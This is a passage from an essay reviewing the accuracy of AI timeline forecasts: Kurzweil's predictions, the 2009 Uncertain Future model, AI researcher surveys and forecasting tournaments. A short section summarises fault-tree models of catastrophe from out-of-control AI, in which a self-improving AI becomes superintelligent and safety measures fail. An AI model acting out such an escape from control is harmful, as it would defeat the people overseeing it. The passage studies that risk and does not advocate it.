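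Armstrong and his co-authors called the 42% impressive because many of the statements were specific. But nobody else had made forecasts on the same 172 statements, so there is no baseline, and some of the statements were easy to get right. One volunteer marked as false the prediction that intelligent roads would be in use, then marked as true the next prediction, that local roads would still be mostly conventional.

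In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) gave himself a much higher grade. He counted 147 predictions for 2009 and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He combined the first two groups to get 86%. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years, which he thought fair because the book gave dates by decade. Yet AI for Good quotes him as later claiming that 86% "were correct to the year".

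Kurzweil counted 12 late predictions as correct, but this explains little of the gap between his score and that of Armstrong's volunteers. Without those predictions his score would still be 78%, and the volunteers also allowed two extra years. Most of the difference probably comes from how generously he interpreted his predictions. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped iPods to their shirts. For his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard, he counted cameras and music players as computers. Kurzweil and the volunteers also divided the book into different statements, so their percentages are not exactly comparable.

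Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that readers should trust Kurzweil's model of exponential progress more than his personal judgement. That conclusion was reasonable for 2009. By 2019 his predictions were much less accurate, and the model had overestimated how much computing $1,000 would buy.

### How much credit a correct date would deserve

Kurzweil has predicted two different achievements by 2029. He bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by then, meaning that judges could not tell it from a person in conversation. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) also quotes him as expecting an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do" by that year. Only the second prediction is close to HLMI, because a machine could pass the test without being able to do physical work such as repairing a roof.

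Even if AI does reach that level in 2029, Kurzweil's argument would give a much later date with the correct price trend. Starting from 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second for $1,000 in 2022, a doubling every two and a half years would reach his 10¹⁶ in about 2041. Adding the nine years he allowed for software gives 2050. His date could come true only because other errors offset his optimism about prices. AI companies spent far more than $1,000 on hardware, and they found a way to train capable models without first understanding the brain.

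He would deserve credit for expecting growth in computing to bring human-level AI within a few decades, when many AI researchers thought it would take centuries, but much less credit for the exact year. Moravec, who had a similar view of the brain and of hardware, wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that machines would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. The two men differed by two decades mainly because they guessed differently about software, the part of the forecast for which neither had a reliable trend.

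## Combining separate probabilities: The Uncertain Future of 2009

Kurzweil published dates for human-level AI without saying how likely they were. Rayhawk and colleagues criticised him for this in 2009, when they introduced their web application, The Uncertain Future. They worked with the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their application was probably the first public model to combine hardware, brain science, disasters and other influences into one AI timeline.

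*Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, the introduction to The Uncertain Future's site, lists four questions: whether human-level AI is possible in principle, how long it will take under business as usual if so, what happens if a catastrophe interrupts the research, and what happens if people find ways to make researchers smarter. The site's calculation used a Bayes net, which is a set of uncertain quantities plus a map of which ones depend on which, and users could change the numbers but not the map.

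### From answers to a curve

The calculation starts with what the site called neuromorphic AI, a software copy of the brain detailed enough to reproduce its intelligence. Each step has a help page with the mathematics. The first of these, *A5 Math*, multiplies three probabilities for each year:

P(brain-based AI) = P(AI is possible in principle) × P(enough hardware) × P(enough knowledge of the brain)

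The first probability is a fixed number. The third comes from a log-normal distribution over dates, meaning that the logarithm of the number of years since 1950 follows a bell curve. The team chose 1950 because serious AI work began around then. The distribution has a single peak and a long tail of late dates. According to The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it suits quantities known only to within a few orders of magnitude.

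There is enough hardware once the best-funded project can afford to run the brain model:

operations per second per dollar > operations per second needed ÷ dollars available

Users gave log-normal distributions for both quantities on the right. Dividing one by the other means subtracting their logarithms, so the result is also log-normal, and its logarithm has a standard deviation of √(σ₁² + σ₂²). The left side grows with Moore's law and gradually levels off at a value that depends on when the user expects Moore's law to end.

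For human-level AI that does not copy the brain, users drew a single log-normal distribution over dates. The Uncertain Future's *A6 Math* then combines the two kinds:

P(AI) = P(brain-based) + P(other) − P(brain-based) × P(other)

The subtraction avoids counting twice the cases in which both kinds exist. The formula is correct only if the two are independent.

Users estimated the yearly risk of disaster in 2010 and in 2070, separately for a nuclear war that would seriously set back science and for all other disasters. In *A8 Math*, each simulated world has a fixed "disaster-proneness", so a world that is surprisingly dangerous in 2010 is still surprisingly dangerous in 2070.

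Smarter researchers speed everything up, "as though time were running faster", in the words of The Uncertain Future. *A9 Math* measures the effect in research years:

research years per calendar year = A × (100,000 + extra researchers) ÷ 100,000

The 100,000 is the assumed number of ordinary researchers. The extra researchers come from repeated embryo selection, in which scientists would make eggs and sperm from stem cells, pick the best resulting embryo, and use its cells to start again. Each counts as the number of ordinary researchers the user thinks they could replace. A is the boost from all other enhancement, such as drugs and brain implants. If these produce ten extra years of progress by 2050, AI that would have arrived in 2060 arrives in 2050.

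Finally, *A10 Math* combines AI and disaster with the same formula it uses to combine the two kinds of AI. The last graph shows the chance that either one has ended business as usual. A user who thinks nuclear war is likely will see a steep curve even if they think AI is far off.

### An example for 2030

Suppose a user is 90% sure that AI is possible and expects a dollar to buy 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second in 2030. The other inputs below come from the site's suggestions, without the uncertainty about money and disaster risk.

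| Step | Input | Result for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough hardware | 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second needed, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude; $10 million available | 42% |
| Enough brain knowledge | Median 2029 | 55% |
| Brain-based AI | 0.90 × 0.42 × 0.55 | 21% |
| Other AI | Median 2050 | 31% |
| Either kind of AI | 0.21 + 0.31 − 0.21 × 0.31 | 45% |
| Disaster | 1% a year for 20 years | 18% |
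| AI or disaster | 0.45 + 0.18 − 0.45 × 0.18 | 55% |

The 42% arises because $10 million buys 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, 0.6 orders of magnitude less than the median requirement. That gap is only a fifth of a standard deviation, so the probability is a little below 50%.

This example leaves out enhancement. If research had run at 1.5 times its normal speed since 2010, 30 years' worth of research would have been done by 2030. The calculation would then use the probabilities for 2040, and the chance of other AI would rise from 31% to 41%.

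### The distributions on offer

Next to most questions, the site listed experts' claims, with buttons that loaded the team's interpretation of each as a probability distribution. The experts included Moravec, Kurzweil, Bostrom and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, as well as Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain simulation project, and John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence".

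| Component | Based on a claim by | Median date | Chance by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain knowledge | Markram | 2018 | 73% |
| Brain knowledge | Kurzweil | 2029 | 34% |
| Other AI | Moravec (1998) | 2020 | 76% |
| Other AI | Moravec (*Mind Children*) | 2040 | 7% |
| Other AI | Bostrom | 2050 | 28% |
| Other AI | Hofstadter | 2098 | Under 1% |
| Other AI | McCarthy | About 2150 | 2% |

The forecast in the first row did badly because nobody yet knows enough to copy a human brain. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025) put its title question to 12 leading neuroscientists. Most suggested that we may never understand the brain completely, though copying one might require less than a complete understanding.

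The rows for other AI are harder to score because, as with Musk's forecast, the result depends on whether a judge thinks the best models of December 2026 fit the description. The site's human-level AI had to solve problems, take initiative and achieve real-world goals as competently as a person, but it could be worse than people in some areas. Moravec's 76% was the worst forecast in the table if the models do not fit, and Hofstadter's and McCarthy's were the worst if they do. The distribution based on Bostrom, at 28%, would not score very badly in either case, which is a good argument for wide distributions.

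Some of the team's distributions should have been wider. McCarthy had said in 2002 that AI might take five years or 500. The team's version of his forecast puts 90% of the probability between about 2043 and 2375, and well under 1% on AI arriving within five years, which McCarthy had thought possible.

### Money, learning and AI that helps to build AI

The funding guesses for brain-based AI have aged worst. *How much money will be available for the most well-funded neuromorphic AI projects?* suggested $1 million, $10 million, $30 million or $500 million for the leading project's computers. The highest figure assumed that AI would attract as much money as the Human Genome Project. The budget stayed the same until 2070, whichever figure the user chose. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the hardware in a single supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, had cost about $7 billion. Using that budget raises the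 42% in the example to 77%.

Correcting the budget would not have fixed the model, because companies spent the money on AI that does not copy the brain. The half of the calculation that covered such AI had no inputs for budget, hardware, data or training, so users just guessed a date. The FAQ defined this kind of AI as guided by a theory of intelligence, which poorly describes a language model that learns from enormous amounts of text. Language models still belong in the category, because it covered everything not copied from the brain. Breaking a hard question into easier ones therefore did not help forecast the approach that has come closest to human-level AI.

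Even for brain-based AI, the model leaves out algorithmic progress, because it keeps the required computation fixed. Like Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts, it also leaves out the computation needed for training.

The Uncertain Future also has no link from better AI to faster AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes AI companies using their systems to write code, analyse papers and generate training data. The closest equivalent in the 2009 model is the factor A. One suggested distribution for A was based on better software for scientists, "like a superior version of Google Scholar", with a median boost of about 4.5 times by 2070. The formula spreads this growth over sixty years, which gives about 1.5 times by 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was about twice the earlier pace, so the number looks surprisingly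 good. But A depends only on the date, so a breakthrough in AI would not change it, whereas later models make research speed depend on AI itself.

### Embryo selection has not mattered

Four of the five questions about enhancement concerned embryo selection. The site's dates for the first requirement, sequencing a human genome for $1,000, were good. It suggested about 2010, 2011 and 2014 in *Question 9*, and in January 2014 the company Illumina announced a machine that it said could do this.

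The second requirement was eggs and sperm made from stem cells. The site's forecast was that this would happen between 2013 and 2023, based on a 2008 statement by a group of specialists. In 2025 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *In vitro gametogenesis* reported that the technique was still not in clinical use. Some companies help parents choose among ordinary embryos, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, genetic predictions often explain only a few percent of the variation in a trait.

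None of this could have changed a forecast for 2026. The model starts in 2010 and counts selected people as researchers only from the age of 20, so they could not contribute before 2030. Including them was reasonable in a model that ran to 2070, but it is odd that there were four questions about them and only one about all AI not based on the brain.

The disaster component has not mattered so far either, since no nuclear war has set back science. This was likely even at a constant risk of 1% a year, which gives about an 84% chance of avoiding a nuclear war from 2010 to the end of 2026.

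### Fault trees and later structured models

Engineers analyse accidents with a similar tool, the fault tree, which works backwards from an unwanted event through the events that could cause it. Where several events must all happen, engineers multiply their probabilities. Where any one is enough, they use the sum-minus-product formula. Both rules hold only for independent events. Apart from enhancement, The Uncertain Future is close to a fault tree recalculated for every year.

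Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum (2017) drew a fault tree for AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*. Roughly, a catastrophe requires that somebody build an AI that can improve itself, that it become superintelligent, and that the safety measures fail. The Uncertain Future left out self-improvement because its calculation stopped when human-level AI arrived. Barrett and Baum also included actions that might reduce the risk. But their tree has no dates, so its accuracy cannot be judged from events since 2017. It is more useful for finding where a safety measure would help than for predicting when anything will happen.

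In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates put numbers on such a chain by combining conditional probabilities that were each uncertain by orders of magnitude. The best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, and Bates thought it more likely than not that the true risk was below 3%. Bates argues that averages are misleading in such a model, and they can look strange. Suppose a catastrophe needs two independent steps, and each step has a probability of either 1% or 99%, with both values equally likely. In three of the four combinations the risk is below 1%, yet the overall chance of catastrophe is 25%. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should still usually care about the 25%.

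### Does breaking up a forecast make it better?

The Uncertain Future's FAQ made a modest case for combining separate probabilities. If a person's direct guess differs wildly from the answer they get by combining the parts, at least one is wrong, and it is worth finding out which. The FAQ did not assume that the combined answer was better, since the direct guess might draw on information missing from the parts. It also argued that two people who give different dates for AI can find out whether they disagree about hardware, neuroscience or something else, and then discuss that.

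This second benefit has held up well. Because the model kept its parts separate, it is now easy to see errors and successes that a single date for AI would have hidden. The genome dates were good, Markram's was too early, and the budgets were far too small.

The evidence on whether splitting an estimate into parts makes it more accurate is mixed. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong had people estimate quantities either directly or by multiplying simpler estimates. Splitting helped when the answer was an extreme number that people were very unsure about, such as the amount of computation needed to match a brain, but it often made other estimates worse. The researchers in such experiments also know that the parts multiply to give the right answer, whereas nobody in 2009 knew what the parts of human-level AI were.

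Even when a model has the right components, how it combines their probabilities can matter as much as the probabilities themselves. The Uncertain Future acknowledged that hardware and brain knowledge were not independent. If a brain copy has to include every neuron, it will need more computing power and better scans than if a coarse copy is enough. In the example for 2030, assuming independence gave brain-based AI a 21% chance. If the two conditions were as strongly correlated as possible, the same inputs would give 0.90 × 0.42, or 38%.

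The number of requirements also matters. If each has an independent 80% chance of being met, five give a 33% chance of success and ten give 11%. A forecaster who keeps adding requirements can therefore make almost anything look unlikely, unless they raise the probability of each one to reflect that the earlier ones have been met.

Wider distributions do not solve these problems. A 2009 user who was very unsure about neuroscience could spread the arrival of brain-based AI over a century, but this would not have made them consider that companies might spend billions of dollars training networks on text. They could allow for such unforeseen developments only in the distribution for other AI, which they had to choose without help from the model.

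## Surveys of AI researchers

Forecasters can also estimate when AI that does not copy the brain will arrive by asking the people trying to build it. In 1972 the British computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 people working in or close to AI. Their median estimate for a computer with "intelligence at adult human level" was 2022, 50 years away, and fewer than a third expected it by 1992. Michie's poll is the oldest in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) and the only one there whose median date has passed. It is also evidence against the common belief that nearly all early AI researchers expected success within a few years.

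The next surveys were small, and most were of people at conferences. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) combined four groups, including members of the Greek AI association and some of the 100 leading AI researchers. Since 2016, AI Impacts has run much larger surveys of people who publish at top AI venues. It released the results of the fourth, from December 2024, in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

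| Survey | Respondents | Question | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | Attendees | Computers can simulate every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 |
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 21 | A machine passes the Turing test | 2040 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 | 35 | Human-level machine intelligence, if no catastrophe halts progress | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 | Machines can do most human professions as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
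| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | HLMI | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | HLMI | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 | AI solves an open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 |

The last row is a date for one task, not for human-level AI.

People at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, might be unusually optimistic about how soon it will arrive. Müller and Bostrom's data fit this. Attendees of one such conference forecast 2040 and leading researchers forecast 2050, though only 29 of the leading researchers replied.

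AI Impacts has tried to avoid attracting enthusiasts to its surveys. In 2023, according to its *FAQ* on methods, it wrote to about 20,000 authors, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and paid people to take part. About 15% replied. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to respond and expected high-level machine intelligence earlier, so a more representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

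### Thirteen years in one year

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* also gave 2060, even though its definition required machines to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks. The date then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and October 2023 surveys.

OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which gave researchers good reason to change their forecasts. Some of the change may also come from who answered, because AI Impacts invited authors from six venues in 2023 and from only two before. But the questions were nearly identical, and the forecast moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, which suggests that the 2022 respondents had underestimated the chance of such rapid progress.

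A forecaster with sound probabilities should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would make it now. One large revision may simply reflect a surprise, but a series of revisions in the same direction is a sign that people are reacting too slowly. The subtitle of the report on the 2024 survey includes the words "sooner than we thought", which suggests that researchers' forecasts moved in the same direction again. Forecasts for the full automation of labour have moved in both directions. Grace and Sandkühler report that the date moved later between 2016 and 2022, to 2164, and then earlier in 2023, to 2116.

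None of this shows that the 2023 survey's date of 2047 is right. In a study published in 2012, Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, most of them public statements rather than survey answers. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away. Experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts, and recent predictions were similar to old ones that had already failed. The 2023 survey's date, 24 years away, is in the same range. A prediction of about 20 years will eventually be correct, but people have made it so often that it is weak evidence on its own.

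### The wording matters more than the year

AI Impacts assigns questions to respondents at random, so different versions of a question go to similar groups. The gap between the two main versions has been very large in every survey:

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | About 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

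The smallest gap between the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor is about five times the 13-year drop in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A journalist's choice to report only one of these two dates therefore matters more than the choice of survey.

The wording of a question can affect forecasts even when the definition of the event stays the same. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, and others for the chance that it happens by a fixed year. In 2016, the median answer to the first version was a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, while respondents asked for its chance within 40 years said 30%.

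It is hard to say which version is better. If people had firm beliefs about the date, it should not matter whether they stated the year or the probability first. Their answers are probably guesses they make when asked, and the question affects what comes to mind.

### Turning answers into one date

The headline date also depends on how researchers combine the answers. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's answers to get a probability for every year. It then averages these probabilities across people and finds the year when the average reaches 50%. This method gives 2061 for the 2016 survey. People also quote 2056, which comes from adding 40 years to 2016.

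Suppose three respondents give HLMI a 95%, 40% and 15% chance of arriving by 2050. The mean is 50%, so the combined forecast gives HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2050. The median is 40%, so combining the same answers by taking the median for each year would put the even-chance date later.

In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski tested how choices of analysis affect the results. Replacing the average with the median had a large effect, but he had very low confidence that it was an improvement. The type of curve fitted to the answers made almost no difference. He was much more confident that reports should show how widely individual answers vary, because a single line on a graph can look like a consensus.

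Adamczewski also suggested pooling the answers for HLMI and full automation because he saw them as nearly the same question, though he was only moderately confident in this choice. For 2023, pooling would give a date between 2047 and 2116. Pooling stops the result from depending on which question a reader sees, but it cannot explain why people answered the two so differently.

### Asking about the past instead

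The economist Robin Hanson thought experts might know more about past progress than about the future. Starting around 2012, he informally surveyed about ten AI researchers on how far their own subfield had moved toward human-level ability in the previous 20 years. About half answered between 5% and 10%. Only one of the six who commented on acceleration had seen any. At 10% every 20 years, a subfield would take 200 years to go from nothing to human level.

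This method is attractive because people who choose a field out of optimism may still describe its history accurately. But Hanson's extrapolation has proved too slow for some subfields. At his rate, the 14 years to 2026 would have added only 7 percentage points. In that time AI went from struggling with ordinary sentences to writing most of the code at leading laboratories. The answers about the past may have been accurate, since the rapid growth of deep learning had barely started, but Hanson was wrong to assume that the next decades would be as slow.

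AI Impacts included similar questions in its 2016 survey and, on a first look, did not find dates as distant as Hanson's. His result may therefore have depended as much on his ten respondents as on the method.

### Scoring the tasks from 2016

AI Impacts' respondents also forecast when AI would reach narrower achievements, and many of these forecasts can now be checked. The 2016 survey included 32 such tasks, from folding laundry to winning at poker. For each task, researchers gave the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

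Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored the median answers about six and a half years later. He subtracted a year to allow for the definition of "feasible", so he used the probabilities for 5.5 years after the survey. He judged that AI had done ten of the tasks, though he thought the true number could be from 7 to 15. The experts' probabilities added up to about nine.

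To calculate a Brier score, Levermore rounded each probability down to the last one the experts had stated. For example, a task with a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten counted as 10%.

| Probability after rounding | Tasks | Done by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

Each task done at 10% adds 0.81 to the total, each task not done at 10% adds 0.01, and every task at 50% adds 0.25 whatever happened:

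(6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) ÷ 32 = 0.21

Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* gives a corrected score of 0.21, though an older copy still gives 0.19. Two days after publishing, Levermore changed his mind about two tasks. He decided that AI had not beaten the very best players of the video game StarCraft II, and that it could explain its own play in a game concisely. The number of tasks he counted as achieved stayed at ten. The StarCraft task's penalty did not change, because its probability was 50%. But the experts had given the explanation task only 10%, so its penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.81. Because the score is an average over just 32 tasks, this one debatable judgement was enough to raise it from 0.19 to 0.21.

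Levermore then tested how the experts would have scored with earlier or later dates. Their score would have worsened to about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected it 1.5 times sooner. Smaller shifts, by a factor of 1.2, also made the score worse. He concluded that the researchers had been about right on the overall speed of progress, and that readers should trust their other dates slightly more.

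The experts were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks at random, one shuffle scored 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would advance fastest. However, giving every task the same 28% chance (nine in 32) would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the experts. Text and code advanced faster than they expected, while games and robotics advanced more slowly. These errors roughly cancelled in the total.

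There is other evidence that the good total was partly luck. When AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, respondents still thought AI was about five years from doing several tasks that ChatGPT could do within months of the survey.

### The same tasks in 2026

For 28 of the 32 tasks, the 2016 respondents gave AI at least an even chance of success by the end of 2026. Some outcomes are still hard to judge, such as whether AI can write a song "good enough" for the top forty, because reaching the chart depends on taste and marketing as well as ability. The outcomes below are clearer, and those for early 2023 are Levermore's judgements.

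| Task | Even chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | Done in 2019 |
| Beat the best people at Angry Birds | 2020 | Not done by early 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2021 | Not done by early 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as people | Late 2021 | Not done by early 2023 |
| Get high marks for a high-school essay | 2023 | Done in 2023 |
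| Transcribe speech as well as people | 2026 | Done by early 2023 |
| Write good Python code | 2026 | Done by early 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | Done in 2025 |

The evidence for the essay task is GPT-4's top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays. The survey question was about feasibility, and a game that nobody attempts will look infeasible to anyone who checks only published results. For example, laboratories lost interest in StarCraft after DeepMind's AlphaStar beat almost all human players in 2019.

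The largest error in the table concerns the Putnam, a difficult mathematics contest for university students in North America. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best student scored 90. The 2016 respondents had given less than a 10% chance that AI would be able to do this before 2031.

The only task the researchers expected to take even longer was coming up with and proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, for which their median forecast was 50 years, or 2066. By December 2026 AI could clearly prove such theorems. It is less clear whether it could routinely choose good ones, because people still picked many of the famous problems it solved.

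### The mathematics miss

Respondents to the December 2024 survey had eight more years of evidence and made a similar mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven mathematical problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by 2024.

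Twenty-one months later, in September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem that asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

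The respondents' median forecast was a wait of about 29 years, about 17 times the actual wait. In Levermore's earlier test, changing the 2016 forecasts by a factor of 1.5 was enough to make them clearly worse.

Some respondents surely gave dates earlier than the median, and the errors over the Putnam, the journal theorems and the Millennium problems may all come from one mistaken belief about AI and mathematics. But that belief was wrong by decades, and researchers still held it in the last survey despite evidence against it. Five months earlier, in July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems had reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

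Few other people did much better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of the panel put the chance at 30% or lower, and another quarter at 81% or higher, according to Sarma and colleagues. Todd, who generally forecast faster progress than most, had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former head, did predict it in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

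### Why the nearer tasks went better

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Levermore averaged over 32 tasks, so surprisingly early successes in language could offset late ones in robotics, whereas the Millennium question is a single item. Many of the 2016 forecasts were also poor when taken individually.

Progress on a task is also easier to forecast when machines can already do some of it. In 2016 speech recognition worked fairly well, and researchers could see how quickly the error rates were falling. They had no similar measure for famous open problems, because AI had solved none of them and the count would stay at zero until AI was good enough to solve one.

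Faster progress after 2024 explains some, but not most, of the error. If AI research doubles in speed, a task that was 29 years away arrives in about 15 years, not two. The respondents must also have misjudged how much progress the task required to have been wrong by a factor of 17.

They may have expected a large gap between winning contests and solving these problems because the gap is large for people. A student can win contests and never prove anything new, and the best mathematicians had failed at these problems for decades. Todd says his own estimate was low partly because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and "genuinely novel insights", but the gap turned out to be small for AI.

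Mathematics also suits the way developers train AI. A computer can check a final answer or a formal proof, so a model can train on an enormous number of problems without a person marking each attempt. Laundry folding has no comparable method, and every attempt takes time and a real or simulated shirt. This probably explains why progress in mathematics ran ahead of the forecasts while progress in laundry folding fell behind them, although researchers in 2016 could hardly have known how well this kind of training would work.

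These errors have opposite implications for the HLMI date of 2047. The mathematics results are a good reason to expect AI to do many purely intellectual tasks sooner than researchers said, especially those whose answers a computer can check. But HLMI also covers physical tasks, and its date depends on whichever task takes longest. The 2016 respondents were too optimistic about robots folding laundry, and robots could still be worse than people at some manual work long after AI has surpassed every mathematician.

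## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

When Levermore scored the 2016 survey, he had to decide years later whether AI had beaten StarCraft's best players or explained its own play in a game. Organisers of forecasting tournaments and standing panels try to settle such matters in advance by specifying what will decide each question and when, and they plan from the start to score the answers. Many also reward accuracy and let participants revise their forecasts as news arrives. Participants often give several points of a probability distribution, such as the benchmark scores that AI has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of staying below, so that organisers can check how sure they were as well as how close they came.

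### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Participants forecast the best score any AI would have on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics contests, and MMLU is the broad exam on which GPT-3 had scored about 44%. The other two test whether AI can recognise actions in videos and classify images altered to fool it.

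| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. The forecasters had expected AI to pass 50% on MATH only in 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly fast. The record was still about 7%, lower than they had forecast, until a model called Minerva reached 50.3% on the day the forecasts came due.

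The prizes came to only about $20 per person for each question, so forecasters may not have tried very hard. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and an interest in AI, which gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH record would be above 50.3% in 2026. Knowing the field did not guarantee a better forecast either. Alexander Wei, then Steinhardt's doctoral student, predicted a MATH score of 30% for July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Wei recalled this when he announced that an OpenAI model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*.

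Some forecasters did better in the second year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared the new results with forecasts from the summer of 2022, including his own. The MATH record had risen to 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU record was somewhat above his median for that benchmark. The crowd forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing methods would already give about 74%.

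### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Contests like Steinhardt's work because the answers arrive within a year or so. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to threats to humanity's survival, because feedback is slow and it is hard to find early events that indicate the long-run outcome. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in June 2022, therefore rewarded participants for writing arguments that improved other people's forecasts as well as for accuracy. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages over four months.

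Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered up to 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on them. Four of the 38 concerned AI's performance on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a test with questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

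| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results at least twice the probability that superforecasters did. If the results were independent, a reader who had trusted the two groups equally should now favour the experts on such questions by about 65 to one. If all four came from a single surprise about language models, the odds are closer to three to one.

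In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters were 95% sure that the MATH record would be below 55% in 2024. Minerva had just reached 50%, and Steinhardt suspects that the experts knew about this in time and the superforecasters did not. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in later stages, but not by enough.

### A narrow gold medal

The Olympiad result also surprised people outside the tournament. Christiano had given gold by 2025 an 8% chance, close to the experts' figure. Yudkowsky had given it 16% or more, the highest of the four forecasts, but like the others he had thought it unlikely.

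AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was also a close call. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. If one more problem had been as hard as the sixth, neither model would have won gold. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano had given a 4% chance to AI solving the hardest problem of any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and both models failed to solve the hardest problem in 2025.

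This luck makes the low forecasts slightly more forgivable, but AI had already reached silver-medal standard in 2024, so a 2.3% chance of gold by 2025 still looks far too low.

### Why the experts tied overall

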